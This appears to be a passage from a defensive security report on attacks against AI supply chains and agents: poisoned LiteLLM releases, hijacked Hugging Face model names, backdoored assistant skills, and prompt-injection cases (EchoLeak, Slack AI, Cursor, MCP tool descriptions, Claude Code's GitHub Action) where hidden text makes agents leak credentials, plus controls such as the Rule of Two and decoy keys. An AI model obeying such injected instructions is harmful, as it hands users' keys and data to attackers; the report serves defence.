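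LiteLLM and PyPI disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which blocks further downloads. PyPI's figure is more believable because PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. According to PyPI, LiteLLM normally gets 15 to 20 million installs a week, or about 1,700 a minute, so there would be only about 68,000 installs of any version in 40 minutes. There would be about 260,000 in 2 hours and 32 minutes, which means a little under half of them took whatever version was newest.

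Downloads can outnumber victims because one build system can install the same package many times a day. The people at risk had installed LiteLLM without specifying a version, or had installed other software that did so. LiteLLM's official container image was safe because its developers had fixed the version of every package in it.

Mercor, a company that supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). It is unclear how Lapsus$ got the data, though researchers at Wiz think TeamPCP had begun working with the group.

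In August, the security company Hudson Rock provided the best measure of the damage when it analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of the stolen data. It linked the archive to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. A company may be on that list only because a supplier's machine held a login for one of its services, so the figure is closer to the number of companies that need to check for a break-in than the number that had one.

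### Models that contain programs

A downloaded model, like an installed package, can run its uploader's code, because many models come as pickle files, which can execute code as soon as Python loads them.

Safer formats, the best known of which is safetensors, store only a model's weights and a description of how they are arranged. These formats contain no code for the loading program to run, which protects the person loading the weights. But a model's Hugging Face repository can also contain code, and some models don't work without it. A user also can't tell from the format whether someone has altered the weights.

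Hugging Face scans pickle files for suspicious instructions. In early 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found malicious models that the scanner had missed. The attackers had packed the models in an unusual way that the scanner could not read properly, but Python could still run the code.

### Deleted authors and reused names

The name of a model that was safe when an engineer chose it can later refer to a different model. Hugging Face identifies a model by the author's name and the model's name, and many programs download it using only those two names. Unit 42 found that when an author deletes their account, anyone can register the author's name again and upload another model under the original model's name. Programs that still use those names then download the replacement without an error. MITRE records the technique in ATLAS as case AML.CS0065.

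Attackers can sometimes take over the old name of a transferred model too. When an author transfers a model to a new owner, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. Anvilogic explains that if the old name later becomes free and an attacker registers it, the attacker's model takes precedence over the redirect. SC Media points out that this may attract less suspicion than reusing a deleted model's name, because the model never stops working. After a deletion, requests fail until somebody takes the name, and an engineer might notice the failures.

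Unit 42 tested the idea on Google's Vertex AI, which still listed and endorsed a model whose author's account was gone. The researchers registered the author's name and uploaded a model containing a program that connected back to their servers. SecurityWeek reports that when Vertex AI ran the model, the researchers gained access to the environment hosting it. They also demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and found thousands of open-source projects exposed to it.

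Palo Alto Networks reported the findings to Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face. Google now scans its catalogue every day for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist. That probably catches most cases, but the scan would miss a model if a stranger took the account name before the next scan. It also doesn't protect a company whose own code fetches models by name. Brackwater could avoid the problem by keeping a copy of its open model in its own model store, or by asking Hugging Face for one exact revision, which a replacement would not contain.

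### A skill for an AI assistant

Users of the AI assistant OpenClaw can add skills, small plug-ins they download from a marketplace called ClawHub. In January 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly uploaded a skill with a backdoor and used bots to push its download count above 4,000. This made it the most downloaded skill on the site, according to ClawSouls. MITRE's catalogue records that 16 users ran it within eight hours.

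The sixteen people were far fewer than the 4,000 faked downloads, but each gave the skill access to everything their assistant could reach. The package attacks relied on software that victims already used and trusted, whereas a high download count was enough to get people to use this skill. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* describes criminals who registered as developers on the same marketplace, ClawHub, and uploaded malicious skills in bulk, disguised as ordinary plug-ins.

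### The second attack on LiteLLM

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process. It stopped using long-lived keys to publish on PyPI, moved its security scans into an isolated environment, separated testing from release and began signing its container images. It also restricted publishing to one account tied to one laptop in its office, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. On 21 October 2026, thieves published a malicious version, 1.107.0, through this process.

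In May, LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool it used to run AI agents. The company removed the file but didn't revoke the key. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the theft of three GitHub tokens to that key. LiteLLM's first report, parts of which it later corrected, suggested that the thieves had found the tokens in the tool's logs, because the coding assistant Claude Code sometimes includes a user's GitHub token in the text it sends.

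The thieves used one engineer's token to switch off the protection on the release code and point the release process at a lookalike repository, Berri-AI instead of BerriAI. They used a second engineer's account to approve the release and a third engineer's account to delete the records. LiteLLM had also loosened its own rules that week so that two engineers could send customers daily fixes.

The package was on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes. The container images, which had been safe in March, were also malicious this time for about two and a half hours, including the one labelled as the latest. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, gives Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) puts normal demand at about 23 million downloads a week, or about 237,000 in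 1 hour and 44 minutes. About a fifth of downloads were therefore of the new version, compared with nearly half in March. Some users may have learned to wait before updating, though the two counts come from different organisations.

This malware also looked for the login files of the coding assistants Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor. About four and a half hours after the data left the victims' machines, the attackers began testing stolen AWS credentials and checking whether they could reach models on Bedrock. Wiz linked this activity to LLMjacking. Checking for the infection with pip was risky because pip is a Python program, so starting it would run the malware again. LiteLLM advised affected users to delete the malicious files by hand first, and preferably to rebuild the whole environment.

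### Pinning, waiting and signing

The simplest protection is to pin a package, which means requesting one exact version instead of the newest. But a version number is a label that can be moved to different code, as Trivy's attackers did. A lock file protects against this by listing every package a program needs, including dependencies of dependencies, with a checksum for each. A checksum is a short value calculated from a file's contents, so it changes if the file does, and the installer rejects any file that doesn't match. PyPI warns that pip's "freeze" function, which many developers use for this purpose, records only names and versions.

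Lock files work well for Brackwater's web application, whose packages change only when somebody decides to change them. They work less well in notebooks, where data scientists install packages as they need them. For this kind of use, PyPI recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore packages newer than, say, three days. Version 26.1 of pip added support for both lock files and cooldowns. A cooldown relies on somebody else finding the malware first. Researchers who scan new packages will often do so, but if everyone waited and nobody scanned, the malware would still be undetected when the cooldown ended.

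A project can also stop storing its publishing keys. Under PyPI's Trusted Publishers, the build system proves its identity and receives a short-lived token for each release, much as in workload identity federation. A thief who copies the environment variables then gets no lasting publishing key. PyPI can also attach a record of which process produced the package, and signatures do a similar job for container images. Both show where a file came from, but not whether it is harmless. LiteLLM wrote that in October its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malware.

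The table applies each fix to the three package attacks:

| Fix | PyTorch nightly, 2022 | LiteLLM, March 2026 | LiteLLM, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock file with checksums | Works, but nightly users want a new version every day | Works | Works for the package; container images need their own checksum |
| Three-day cooldown | Works until 28 December, then fails | Works | Works for the package |
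| Checking who built the release | No help, since the name was new on PyPI | Would reveal an upload from outside the usual process | Signature valid, but the build record names the wrong repository |
| Publishing without stored keys | No help, since the stranger used their own account | Probably prevents it | No help, since the thieves ran the release process |

The hyphen in the build record was the only visible sign in October, and few people read build records. A program could compare the recorded repository with the expected one before every installation and block it if they differ. In November LiteLLM also stopped storing a key for signing its images. Attackers can no longer steal that key from storage, but an attacker who controls the pipeline can still make the pipeline sign anything.

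Leaving a package out avoids these problems. In May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including the official package of the French model developer Mistral. LiteLLM was unaffected because it calls Mistral's service directly, without installing the package.

Pinned versions and cooldowns also delay security fixes. A company that waited three days before installing every new version would have left its Langflow server vulnerable for about two days after the March attacks began. Dependabot and Renovate, which update packages automatically, skip the cooldown for security fixes by default. An engineer who installs packages by hand has to know that a fix is urgent and override the delay herself.

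## AI agents as holders of credentials and as a way in

The malware in LiteLLM's October release looked for the login files of coding assistants. These files are useful to a thief because an AI agent needs credentials to do its work. For example, an agent needs access to the code repository to fix bugs and to the mailbox to answer email. If Brackwater connects an assistant to eight services, anyone who controls the assistant can use all eight.

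Like a password manager, an AI agent can hold many credentials, but it may also read messages from strangers and act on them. An attacker can therefore sometimes use the agent's credentials just by getting text in front of it. Unlike a poisoned package, the text doesn't have to contain a program.

### How text becomes an instruction

An agent sends its language model a single text containing the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent has fetched, such as an email or a web page. In a prompt injection, an outsider gets instructions into that text, and the model follows them as if the developer or user had written them. According to PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, this works because a model can't distinguish the developer's instructions from the rest of the text. Training helps models ignore many such attempts, but nothing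 in the software forces them to. Programmers stopped visitors' text from altering database queries by sending the text and the query to the database separately, but language models have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from other text.

Suppose Brackwater publishes a small program for viewing claim forms on GitHub and has an agent sort the bug reports:

1. A stranger files a report about a fault, with a paragraph asking for the machine's settings.
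2. GitHub's automation starts the agent on a temporary machine and passes it the report.
3. The agent takes the paragraph as part of its task and opens the settings, which include an API key.
4. The agent posts its reply, with the key, under the report, where anyone can read it.

The stranger needs only a free GitHub account, and nobody at Brackwater has to click on anything.

Attackers can also exploit an AI agent's access by email. In the EchoLeak case, which MITRE added to ATLAS in June 2026, researchers at Aim Security showed that they could attack a Microsoft 365 Copilot user by sending one message, which the user didn't have to open. When Copilot retrieved the message while answering a question, it followed the instructions inside, searched the data that the user could access and sent some of it to an address the researchers controlled. The sender needed no account at the victim's company.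 Microsoft has fixed the flaw, and MITRE notes no evidence that criminals used it.

### Secrets in documents that an assistant can search

In August 2024, PromptArmor tested RAG Credential Harvesting (AML.T0082) against Slack AI, which answers questions using a company's Slack messages. The technique is one of the three ATLAS credential techniques that depend on agents or document search.

In one test of Slack AI, a developer kept an API key in a private channel that only she could see. An attacker in the same workspace created a public channel, invited nobody, and posted an instruction there. Slack AI searches public channels that the user hasn't joined, so when the developer asked it for her key, it found both messages. It followed the instruction and showed her an error message with a link to sign in again. The link's address contained the key, so clicking it would have sent the key to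 the attacker's website.

This attack requires more from the victim than the bug report attack does. The attacker needed an account in the workspace and had to wait for the developer to request her key and click the link. But the attacker didn't need to know what the private channel contained. The answer also cited only the developer's own channel, so she had no reason to suspect another source.

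Slack replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient, since any member is meant to be able to search public channels. The attacker's post was in a public channel, but the key was not. PromptArmor published its findings, and SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* reports that Slack announced a fix a day later.

Slack AI also began reading uploaded files on 14 August, the day PromptArmor first reported the problem. PromptArmor thought it highly likely that a document with hidden instructions would have the same effect if an employee uploaded it, which would let someone outside the company carry out the attack. PromptArmor had not tested this, as it finished testing before the change.

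### Secrets that an agent's tools can reach

In AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting (AML.T0098), the attacker gets an agent to search for credentials with its own tools. Schulz, Yeung and Bonner (2025) demonstrated this for the security company HiddenLayer in *How Hidden Prompt Injections Can Hijack AI Code Assistants Like Cursor*. They hid instructions in a project's README, the introductory file that most people open first. The instructions could make Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, give up the developer's API keys and private login keys. The attack depended on several flaws in Cursor, which the researchers combined and reported.

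Microsoft found a similar problem in the Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent inside GitHub's automation. People use it to review proposed changes and answer bug reports. The agent runs on a temporary machine that may also hold cloud credentials and keys for publishing packages.

Anthropic had isolated the agent's shell commands from the machine's secrets in cases where strangers could start the agent. But Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) explains that the agent's file-reading tool worked outside this isolation and could open a system file that lists the running program's environment variables.

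The researchers built a test workflow and let users without write access start it, which turned on Anthropic's protection. They then gave the agent the kind of text that arrives in a bug report. The agent opened the file and returned the Anthropic API key. The text also got the key past the model's safety training and GitHub's secret scanner. Whether a real attacker could have collected the key would depend on the project's settings, such as whether the agent could post comments or fetch web pages.

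Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026. On 5 May Anthropic released version 2.1.128 of Claude Code, which refuses to open such files. A frontier model examined the system from outside for an hour without finding the flaw, and the researchers found it only after giving a model the program's code and directing its search.

The security company Tenable (2026) had reported another flaw in the same action in February, and exploiting it didn't require deceiving the model. When the action worked on a proposed change, it loaded settings from the proposer's files. Those settings could name a program, which started without approval when somebody with the necessary rights triggered the action. The program could read every secret in the workflow. Version 1.0.78 of the action fixed the flaw.

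### Secrets in an agent's own settings

Agents often keep the credentials for their tools in a settings file, and stealing them from there is the technique called Credentials from AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0083). Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside services. Each tool comes with a description, which the model reads to learn what the tool does and how to use it.

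Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) described a tool that appeared only to add two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions for the model to first read Cursor's settings file and the user's private login key, then include them in an extra field when using the tool. In the company's experiment, Cursor's agent followed these instructions, and the tool's server received both files.

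Cursor asked the user to approve the tool call, but the window showed a simplified version of what the agent was about to send. Even the expanded view hid the login key, so the user approved what looked like a request to add numbers.

Invariant Labs then connected Cursor to a trusted email tool alongside the malicious one. The malicious tool's description said that all email had to go to a particular address, and the agent sent it there even when the user named another recipient. The attack didn't require anyone to use the malicious tool. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) reports the same effect and calls it "line jumping", because the tool influences the model before the user can approve anything. Redirected email can also expose credentials, since many services send password resets by email.

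A tool's author can also change the description after the user has approved it. Invariant Labs therefore recommends recording a checksum of each description and refusing to run a tool whose description has changed. Package managers use lock files to check packages in the same way.

### Taking a session through a chatbot or a link

Lenovo's customer service chatbot, Lena, passed conversations to support workers who had valuable credentials that it lacked. In an exercise that MITRE dates to August 2025, Cybernews researchers set out to take a support worker's session cookie. They sent Lena an apparent product question that also requested an answer containing web code. They then asked for a human, whose browser ran the saved code.

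The attack through Lenovo's chatbot, Lena, relied on its answers being displayed as web code instead of plain text. Correcting this older kind of mistake would have stopped the attack whatever Lena wrote. Cybernews blames language models' "people-pleasing" in the copy of its report kept by the AI Incident Database. MITRE says an attacker with a working cookie could have accessed Lenovo's support platform, including customer conversations. Lenovo acknowledged the problem and said it had taken corrective action.

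The OpenClaw flaw, CVE-2026-25253, could also be exploited through a browser. Clicking a malicious link leaked the owner's token, which a researcher at DepthFirst could take within milliseconds. The linked page could reach the assistant because the browser was on the same machine, much as in the Ray flaw that bypassed firewalls.

With the token, the researcher could turn off confirmation requests, move the assistant out of its container and run commands directly on the machine. The confirmation requests and container protected the owner from the agent's mistakes, but anyone with the token could disable them. OpenClaw's threat model, which follows ATLAS, lists token theft under initial access, while MITRE files the flaw's technique under credential access. For a personal assistant, credential access and initial access are nearly the same event, because the token gives access to the assistant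 and everything connected to it.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

Microsoft began its research after seeing people attempt prompt injection in public repositories that used agents from several companies. Some hid their instructions in parts of a bug report that a browser doesn't display but a model reads. In one case, somebody used a copy of a large documentation project whose agent could read files and propose changes. They filed what looked like a feature request, and the agent responded by proposing a change that added hidden code to a page. If the project had accepted the change, visitors' browsers would have sent their session tokens to the attacker. Microsoft thinks the person was using the copy to practise.

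The impostor of the Postmark email tool harmed real users. MITRE records that its author first published harmless versions, waited until the tool had more than 1,000 downloads a week, and then released an update that secretly copied every email to the author. The tool's code did the copying, so the model didn't have to follow any hidden instruction.

In January 2026 Jamieson O'Reilly, who planted the backdoored skill on ClawHub, found hundreds of control pages for OpenClaw, then called ClawdBot, exposed to the internet. Some had no login, and on others a badly configured proxy let him bypass the login. The settings held Anthropic API keys, Telegram bot tokens, Slack credentials and links for connecting a new device to the owner's Signal account. O'Reilly could also send requests to the assistants, and at least one gave him administrator rights inside its container.

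MITRE labels this case an Exercise because a researcher found the pages, but they belonged to real people. The mistake was the same one that exposed the Ollama servers, but an exposed assistant also gives a stranger access to its owner's accounts and a program that can use them.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI attributes the theft to North Korea, which denies it. Binance published an initial report on 3 November, and The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) and Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026) summarise its account:

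| Date in 2026 | What the attackers did | What they gained |
|---|---|---|
| June | Got a wallet engineer to download a tampered installer while he was setting up an AI coding tool | The names and roles of the wallet team |
| September | Posed as recruiters and sent a second engineer a coding assignment with malware in it | Control of his work computer |
| 20 October | Used that computer and an internal AI tool | Control of two wallet engineers' computers, one with permission to deploy containers |
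| 29 October | Deployed a container with stolen credentials | The ability to make withdrawals |

Binance noticed the malware in June, replaced the engineer's computer and changed his credentials. The thieves therefore probably used new credentials in October, taken after they got into his replacement computer. According to NDTV Profit's *Binance Hack*, the AI tool led them to a token for deploying containers, and the container they deployed reached the service that signs withdrawals.

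Goncalo Magalhaes of the security company Immunefi told The National (*Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn*, 2026) that the wallets' private keys had not leaked and Binance's own systems had signed the thieves' withdrawals. He also saw no sign of AI in the attack, though he was speaking on 30 October, before Binance had mentioned its internal tool.

Ori Segal, who heads the security company Cybore, argues that Binance's internal AI tool was the new part of the hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he contrasts it with the usual worry that hackers will bring their own AI. UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack* lists the steps he says needed no language model: the infected installer, the fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and the overly broad permission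 to deploy containers.

Segal's list is convincing, and North Korean groups have used fake interviews for years. One possible exception is what Binance called "an advanced transaction-authorization method" (quoted in ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages*), which NDTV Profit identifies as the abuse of an Ethereum feature for changing wallet permissions. The method may be unusual in a theft of this size, but it is unrelated to AI.

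It is harder to tell whether the AI step was new. Head Topics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* points out that Binance didn't explain what the tool was or how it gave the thieves control of the computers. The thieves may have tricked an agent into using its permissions for them, which would support Segal's view. Or they may have opened the tool with the second engineer's login and used it as he could, in which case it was like any other powerful internal program, and intruders have long misused those. ITPro writes that the thieves used a flaw in the tool, but the wording in the statement it quotes is only "compromised internal AI tooling".

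Under either explanation, the thieves needed only one engineer's computer and one tool to control two colleagues' computers. Binance could have prevented that step by limiting what the tool could do, even without knowing which trick the thieves would use.

An engineer who has installed something suspicious during a job interview may delay reporting it, because that means admitting to using a work computer to look for a new job. Segal suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish such reports, and that candidates run interview assignments on a temporary virtual machine.

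### Filtering the text or limiting the agent

Specialists disagree about where to put most of the effort. One approach is to inspect what an agent reads and writes and block anything that looks like an attack. HiddenLayer and Invariant Labs both recommend this and sell products for it. The other approach is to assume that some attacks will succeed and restrict what the agent can reach or do.

The argument for filtering is that the abilities that make an agent useful also make it dangerous. An agent that handles bug reports is useless if it can't read reports from strangers. A filter lets the agent keep doing its work, stops crude attacks, and can alert someone that an attack is under way.

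However, filters have a poor record against determined attackers, who can keep rewording an instruction and trying again. The EchoLeak researchers got past several protections, including one specifically against prompt injection. Researchers at Zenity took private customer data from a test agent built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Microsoft then blocked the prompts they had used, but MITRE notes that others may still work. Filters also do nothing against flaws like the one Tenable reported, which attackers can exploit without persuading the model.

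Microsoft puts limits first. It recommends the "Agents Rule of Two", under which an agent should never have more than two of three abilities: reading untrusted text, reaching secrets or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside. Its advice to write stricter standing instructions for the agent comes later, as an extra layer that blocks simple attacks. The rule gives these results for four agents that Brackwater might use:

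| Agent | Reads strangers' text | Reaches secrets | Changes or sends things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that drafts letters to claimants | Yes | No, the web application holds the key | No, a clerk sends the letter |
| Bug report agent | Yes | Yes, an API key on its machine | Yes, it posts replies |
| Mailbox assistant | Yes | Yes, passwords and reset links in old email | Yes, it sends email |
| Coding assistant on a laptop | Sometimes, in downloaded projects | Yes | Yes |

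Only the first agent clearly passes. The bug report agent is a harder case because its model needs an API key to run, and that is the kind of credential Microsoft's researchers took. Brackwater could have a separate program hold the key and forward the agent's requests to the model, so the agent never has a copy. An attacker could still make the agent waste money on the model, but a spending cap on the key would limit the loss.

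Limits also fail when they are incomplete. Anthropic had isolated the shell but missed the file-reading tool. Google's Gemini would not use certain sensitive tools while answering a request that included untrusted text, but a researcher got around this in 2024 with instructions that took effect at the user's next message. Such a restriction has to last as long as the untrusted text remains in the conversation.

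The Korean lawyer 이 (2026) argues in *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, a newspaper column on the Binance theft, that telling an agent to ignore outside instructions is not enough. He wants companies to separate permission to read from permission to change, and permission to write from permission to send. An assistant that summarises documents does not need to see every customer's record or to send data to arbitrary addresses. He adds that a valid login proves only who is acting, so companies should also check whether the action is part of the agent's job.

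The evidence favours limits as the main protection and filters as a supplement, because limits still hold after a model has been fooled. Companies will resist limits that make an agent less convenient, and the usual compromise is to ask a person to approve risky actions. This can work, as it did in an exercise by Backslash Security in which a web page led Cursor's agent to try to send out its own settings file, including the credentials in it, but Cursor asked the user before running the command.

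Brackwater could let the mailbox assistant write replies but have an employee send them, which would bring the assistant within the Rule of Two. The employee would need to see the full message and every recipient. Otherwise they could miss a leak, as the Cursor user in Invariant Labs' test did when approving an addition without knowing that a login key would be sent with it.

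## Controls that close several routes at once

Having an employee check outgoing email protects only the mailbox assistant. Brackwater also has to protect notebooks, a training cluster, a model store and a web application, and only two of its engineers have control-side access. It benefits more from controls that work however an intruder gets in. Most of these are ordinary security measures, and each has known ways of failing.

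### From a notebook to the model store

A Brackwater data scientist makes an old private repository public so that she can link to it from a conference talk. One notebook's saved output contains a long-lived cloud key from an early experiment. The key can't read the model store, but it can start new notebook machines, and every notebook machine gets a role that can read the store.

| Time | What happens | What would have stopped it | What would have revealed it |
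|---|---|---|---|
| 16:50 | The key becomes public | A short-lived token, which would have expired long ago | A secret scan before publication |
| 16:58 | A stranger checks that the key works | Revoking the key within eight minutes | A log of requests from unfamiliar addresses |
| 17:30 | The stranger starts a GPU notebook machine | Least privilege, with no right to start machines | An alert on new machines, and later a spending alarm |
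| 17:40 | They fetch the notebook role's token from the metadata service | Nothing | Nothing, since every notebook machine does this |
| 18:10 | They collect keys from a shared notebook folder and try them | Keeping no long-lived keys there | A decoy key in the folder |
| 18:40 | They run hosted models from their own computer with one of those keys | A list of permitted network addresses | A log of model calls, and later a spending alarm |
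| 20:00 | They copy the claims model's weights to an outside server | A narrower notebook role, or a private network that blocks unknown destinations | A log of reads from the model store |

The attacker takes the weights 3 hours and 10 minutes after the repository becomes public. In Codatus's experiment, AWS took 4.5 to 9 hours to restrict leaked keys, so here it would have acted between 21:20 and 01:50, after the weights were gone. Even an earlier restriction might not have affected the notebook machine, which by then had its own role.

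Phishing-resistant login would have made no difference, because the intruder never signed in as a person.

### Credentials that expire

If notebooks had always received their permissions through a machine role, the data scientist would have had no permanent key to print, and any temporary token she printed instead would have expired long before the talk. The same change protects against keys left in containers, laptops and support messages, so most lists of advice put it first. According to CyberMaterial, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also recommends temporary credentials for AI agents, which an organisation can revoke when the agent finishes its task.

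The fourth row of the table shows the limit, since an intruder on the machine receives the role's tokens just as the machine's own programs do. Brackwater can make a copied token less useful by having the model store refuse requests from outside its network. The intruder then has to work from inside, where they are easier to notice.

Federation also depends on the rule that defines who is trusted. If an administrator wants to give tokens to one repository's build system but writes a rule that accepts any repository on the same site, any stranger with a free account could request a token. A company that moves to short-lived tokens but keeps the old keys as a fallback gains very little, since a thief can still use the old keys.

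### Logins tied to a website's address

A passkey or security key resists phishing because it answers each login request in a way that depends on the site:

1. When an engineer registers, her device creates a pair of keys for that website. It keeps the private key and gives the site the public one.
2. At each login the site sends a random number.
3. The device signs the number, and the signature also covers the address of the site that the browser is actually visiting.
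4. The site checks the signature with the public key.

A fake sign-in page has a different address, so the device has no key for it, however convincing the page looks. A six-digit code lacks this protection because the engineer can type it into the fake page, and the attacker can enter it on the real one a few seconds later.

The protection applies only at login. Malware can still take the session cookie afterwards, and an employee can still approve a malicious application, as in the Salesforce campaign. An attacker will also look for the weakest sign-in method the account accepts. At Brackwater, a passkey would not have blocked the former contractor's login key.

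### Permissions that look harmless one at a time

Least privilege would have stopped the Friday intrusion at either of two points, the right to start machines or the notebook role's access to the weights. Neither permission was obviously careless, since data scientists need machines and sometimes test finished models. The problem was the combination, which a review of one permission at a time is likely to miss.

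The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a similar combination in its own AWS research platform. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a copy of the platform that held no real data. AI models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to get access that researchers should not have. They found a five-step path to other users' work and data that required no action from those users. One model found it for under £150. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought a routine review was unlikely to find it.

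The exercise used less than £1,000 of model time, which a company like Brackwater could afford. The engineers' time is the larger cost. AISI got the most reports of serious flaws, and the least reliable ones, by pointing a coding agent at the platform's source code. Some reports described deliberate choices, and others described problems that another part of the system already prevented. This method was the easiest to start but took the most human effort, because AISI's most experienced engineers had to sort the reports. Letting a model test the running system, alone or with a person approving each action, gave more reliable results.

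Some permissions cannot be removed. The inference server must read the weights to run the model, so an intruder who takes over that server can read them too.

### Private networks

Brackwater can keep the training cluster, the notebooks and the inference server on a private network and make staff connect through a company gateway that checks their identity. This closes the route that the ShadowRay attackers used. It also reduces the damage from a new flaw in any of those services, because most outsiders can't reach the service.

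The private network did not keep the Friday intruder out, because the cloud account's control plane accepts requests from the internet. The intruder used it to start a machine inside the private network, and from there could also have reached the training cluster, which requires no credentials.

Controls on outgoing traffic are less common, but they would have mattered more here. A notebook machine needs to reach a package index, a model site and the hosted model service. If the network had blocked all other destinations, the intruder could not have sent the weights directly to their own server. They might still have sent them through a permitted site that accepts uploads. Data scientists also dislike allowlists because they often need sites that aren't on them.

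### Logs, spending alarms and decoy keys

The Friday intruder left records at nearly every step, but no one was reading them. Detection also depends on the monitoring system. In AISI's exercise, one basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A second system, which scanned the cloud environment and ran a small sensor on its machines, flagged repeated attempts to take on credentials and some unexpected traffic.

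Logging model calls helps most where normal use is predictable. Brackwater's web application calls the hosted model service from one address, mainly in office hours, with prompts that all look like letters to claimants. A request from another country at 18:40 on a Friday stands out even if nobody reads the prompt. Keeping the full text helps an investigator find out what a thief did, but it creates a second copy of people's medical details. That copy needs its own permissions and a deletion date.

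A spending alarm would have caught the GPU machine and the hosted models, probably on Saturday, since billing figures often arrive hours late. It would not have caught the theft of the weights, because copying a small model out of a cloud account costs a few dollars at most. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the NCSC advises limiting the request rate for each account, token and session. These limits act immediately, but a thief can stay below them.

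The decoy keys that researchers use to measure theft also work as a tripwire inside a company, because no employee has an honest reason to try one. Suppose the shared notebook folder holds eight keys, of which *d* = 2 are decoys, and the intruder can't tell them apart. If they try *k* of the eight at random, the chance that they touch at least one decoy is

1 − C(8 − *d*, *k*) / C(8, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. One try gives 25%, and three tries give 1 − 20/56, or about 64%. An automated tool that tries all eight is certain to set off the alarm. The NCSC recommends decoys against AI agents for this reason among others, and because an agent that chases a false lead uses up its time and its budget of attempts.

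Decoys won't catch an intruder who already has the access they need. One who took the notebook role's token and went straight to the model store would never have opened the folder containing the decoys. Brackwater's own secret scanner will also trigger the alarm when it tests whether the decoy credentials work, and if that happens every week, people will stop checking the alarm.

### Revoking everything the intruder touched

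Suppose the decoy goes off at 18:10 and an engineer sees the message. Disabling the leaked key takes seconds, and she can switch it back on if something breaks, which she couldn't do after deleting it. But the intruder no longer needs that key, so she also has to stop the new machine, cancel the role's tokens, replace every real key in the shared folder, and look for any login the intruder may have created.

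A cloud provider normally accepts a session token until it expires, even if the credential that started the session has been revoked. On AWS, an administrator can block all tokens issued to a role before a chosen time, but this also interrupts other notebook machines using that role until they fetch new tokens.

Revocation usually fails because the list of keys to revoke is incomplete, as happened at Trivy. Brackwater could prepare by writing down, for each key, which programs use it and who can replace it. A key that only one program uses is much easier to revoke outside working hours than one that five programs share.

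### What ATLAS recommends

MITRE's countermeasures in ATLAS cover these controls unevenly. The catalogue has 37 mitigations, and none is a separate entry for second-factor login, for replacing keys regularly or for storing secrets. This matters most for Valid Accounts and Unsecured Credentials, the techniques that describe most of the Friday intrusion. The table compares the controls with what MITRE writes in the nearest entries:

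| Control | Nearest ATLAS mitigation | What the entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived tokens | Control Access to AI Models and Data in Production (AML.M0019) | How long a credential should last |
| Phishing-resistant login | The same entry, which asks users to verify their identities | The method of verification |
| Least privilege | Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest (AML.M0005), and AML.M0026 for agents | Rights over the cloud account itself |
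| Private networks | Segmentation of AI Agent Components (AML.M0032) | Systems other than agents |
| Logging of model calls | AI Telemetry Logging (AML.M0024) | Who reads the logs |
| Spending limits | Limit AI Service Query Volume and Rate (AML.M0004) | Charges for rented machines |
| Decoy keys | None | |
| Revocation | AML.M0027, which covers retiring an agent | Keys that belong to people and programs |

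The most relevant entries for Exploit Public-Facing Application are Vulnerability Scanning (AML.M0016), which includes checking software dependencies for known flaws, and AML.M0019, which requires users to log in to a model's API. There is no separate entry for installing fixes quickly.

MITRE notes that attackers can get around query limits with stolen credentials, and that logging can deter intruders who want to stay hidden. Encrypting the weights (AML.M0012) protects them if a disk is stolen, but if the notebook role has permission to decrypt them, so does anyone who holds the role's token.

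Eight of the 37 ATLAS mitigations are specifically about AI agents. MITRE seems to leave ordinary account security to ATT&CK and other general guidance. That is reasonable as long as readers know about it, because a team that followed only the ATLAS mitigations could complete them all and still have an old cloud key active.

### Standards for guarding model weights

Theft of the most capable models' weights could give dangerous abilities to criminals or a hostile state, and nobody can revoke a copied file. RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) and proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should withstand. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

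| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Second factor at login, least privilege, a log of access |
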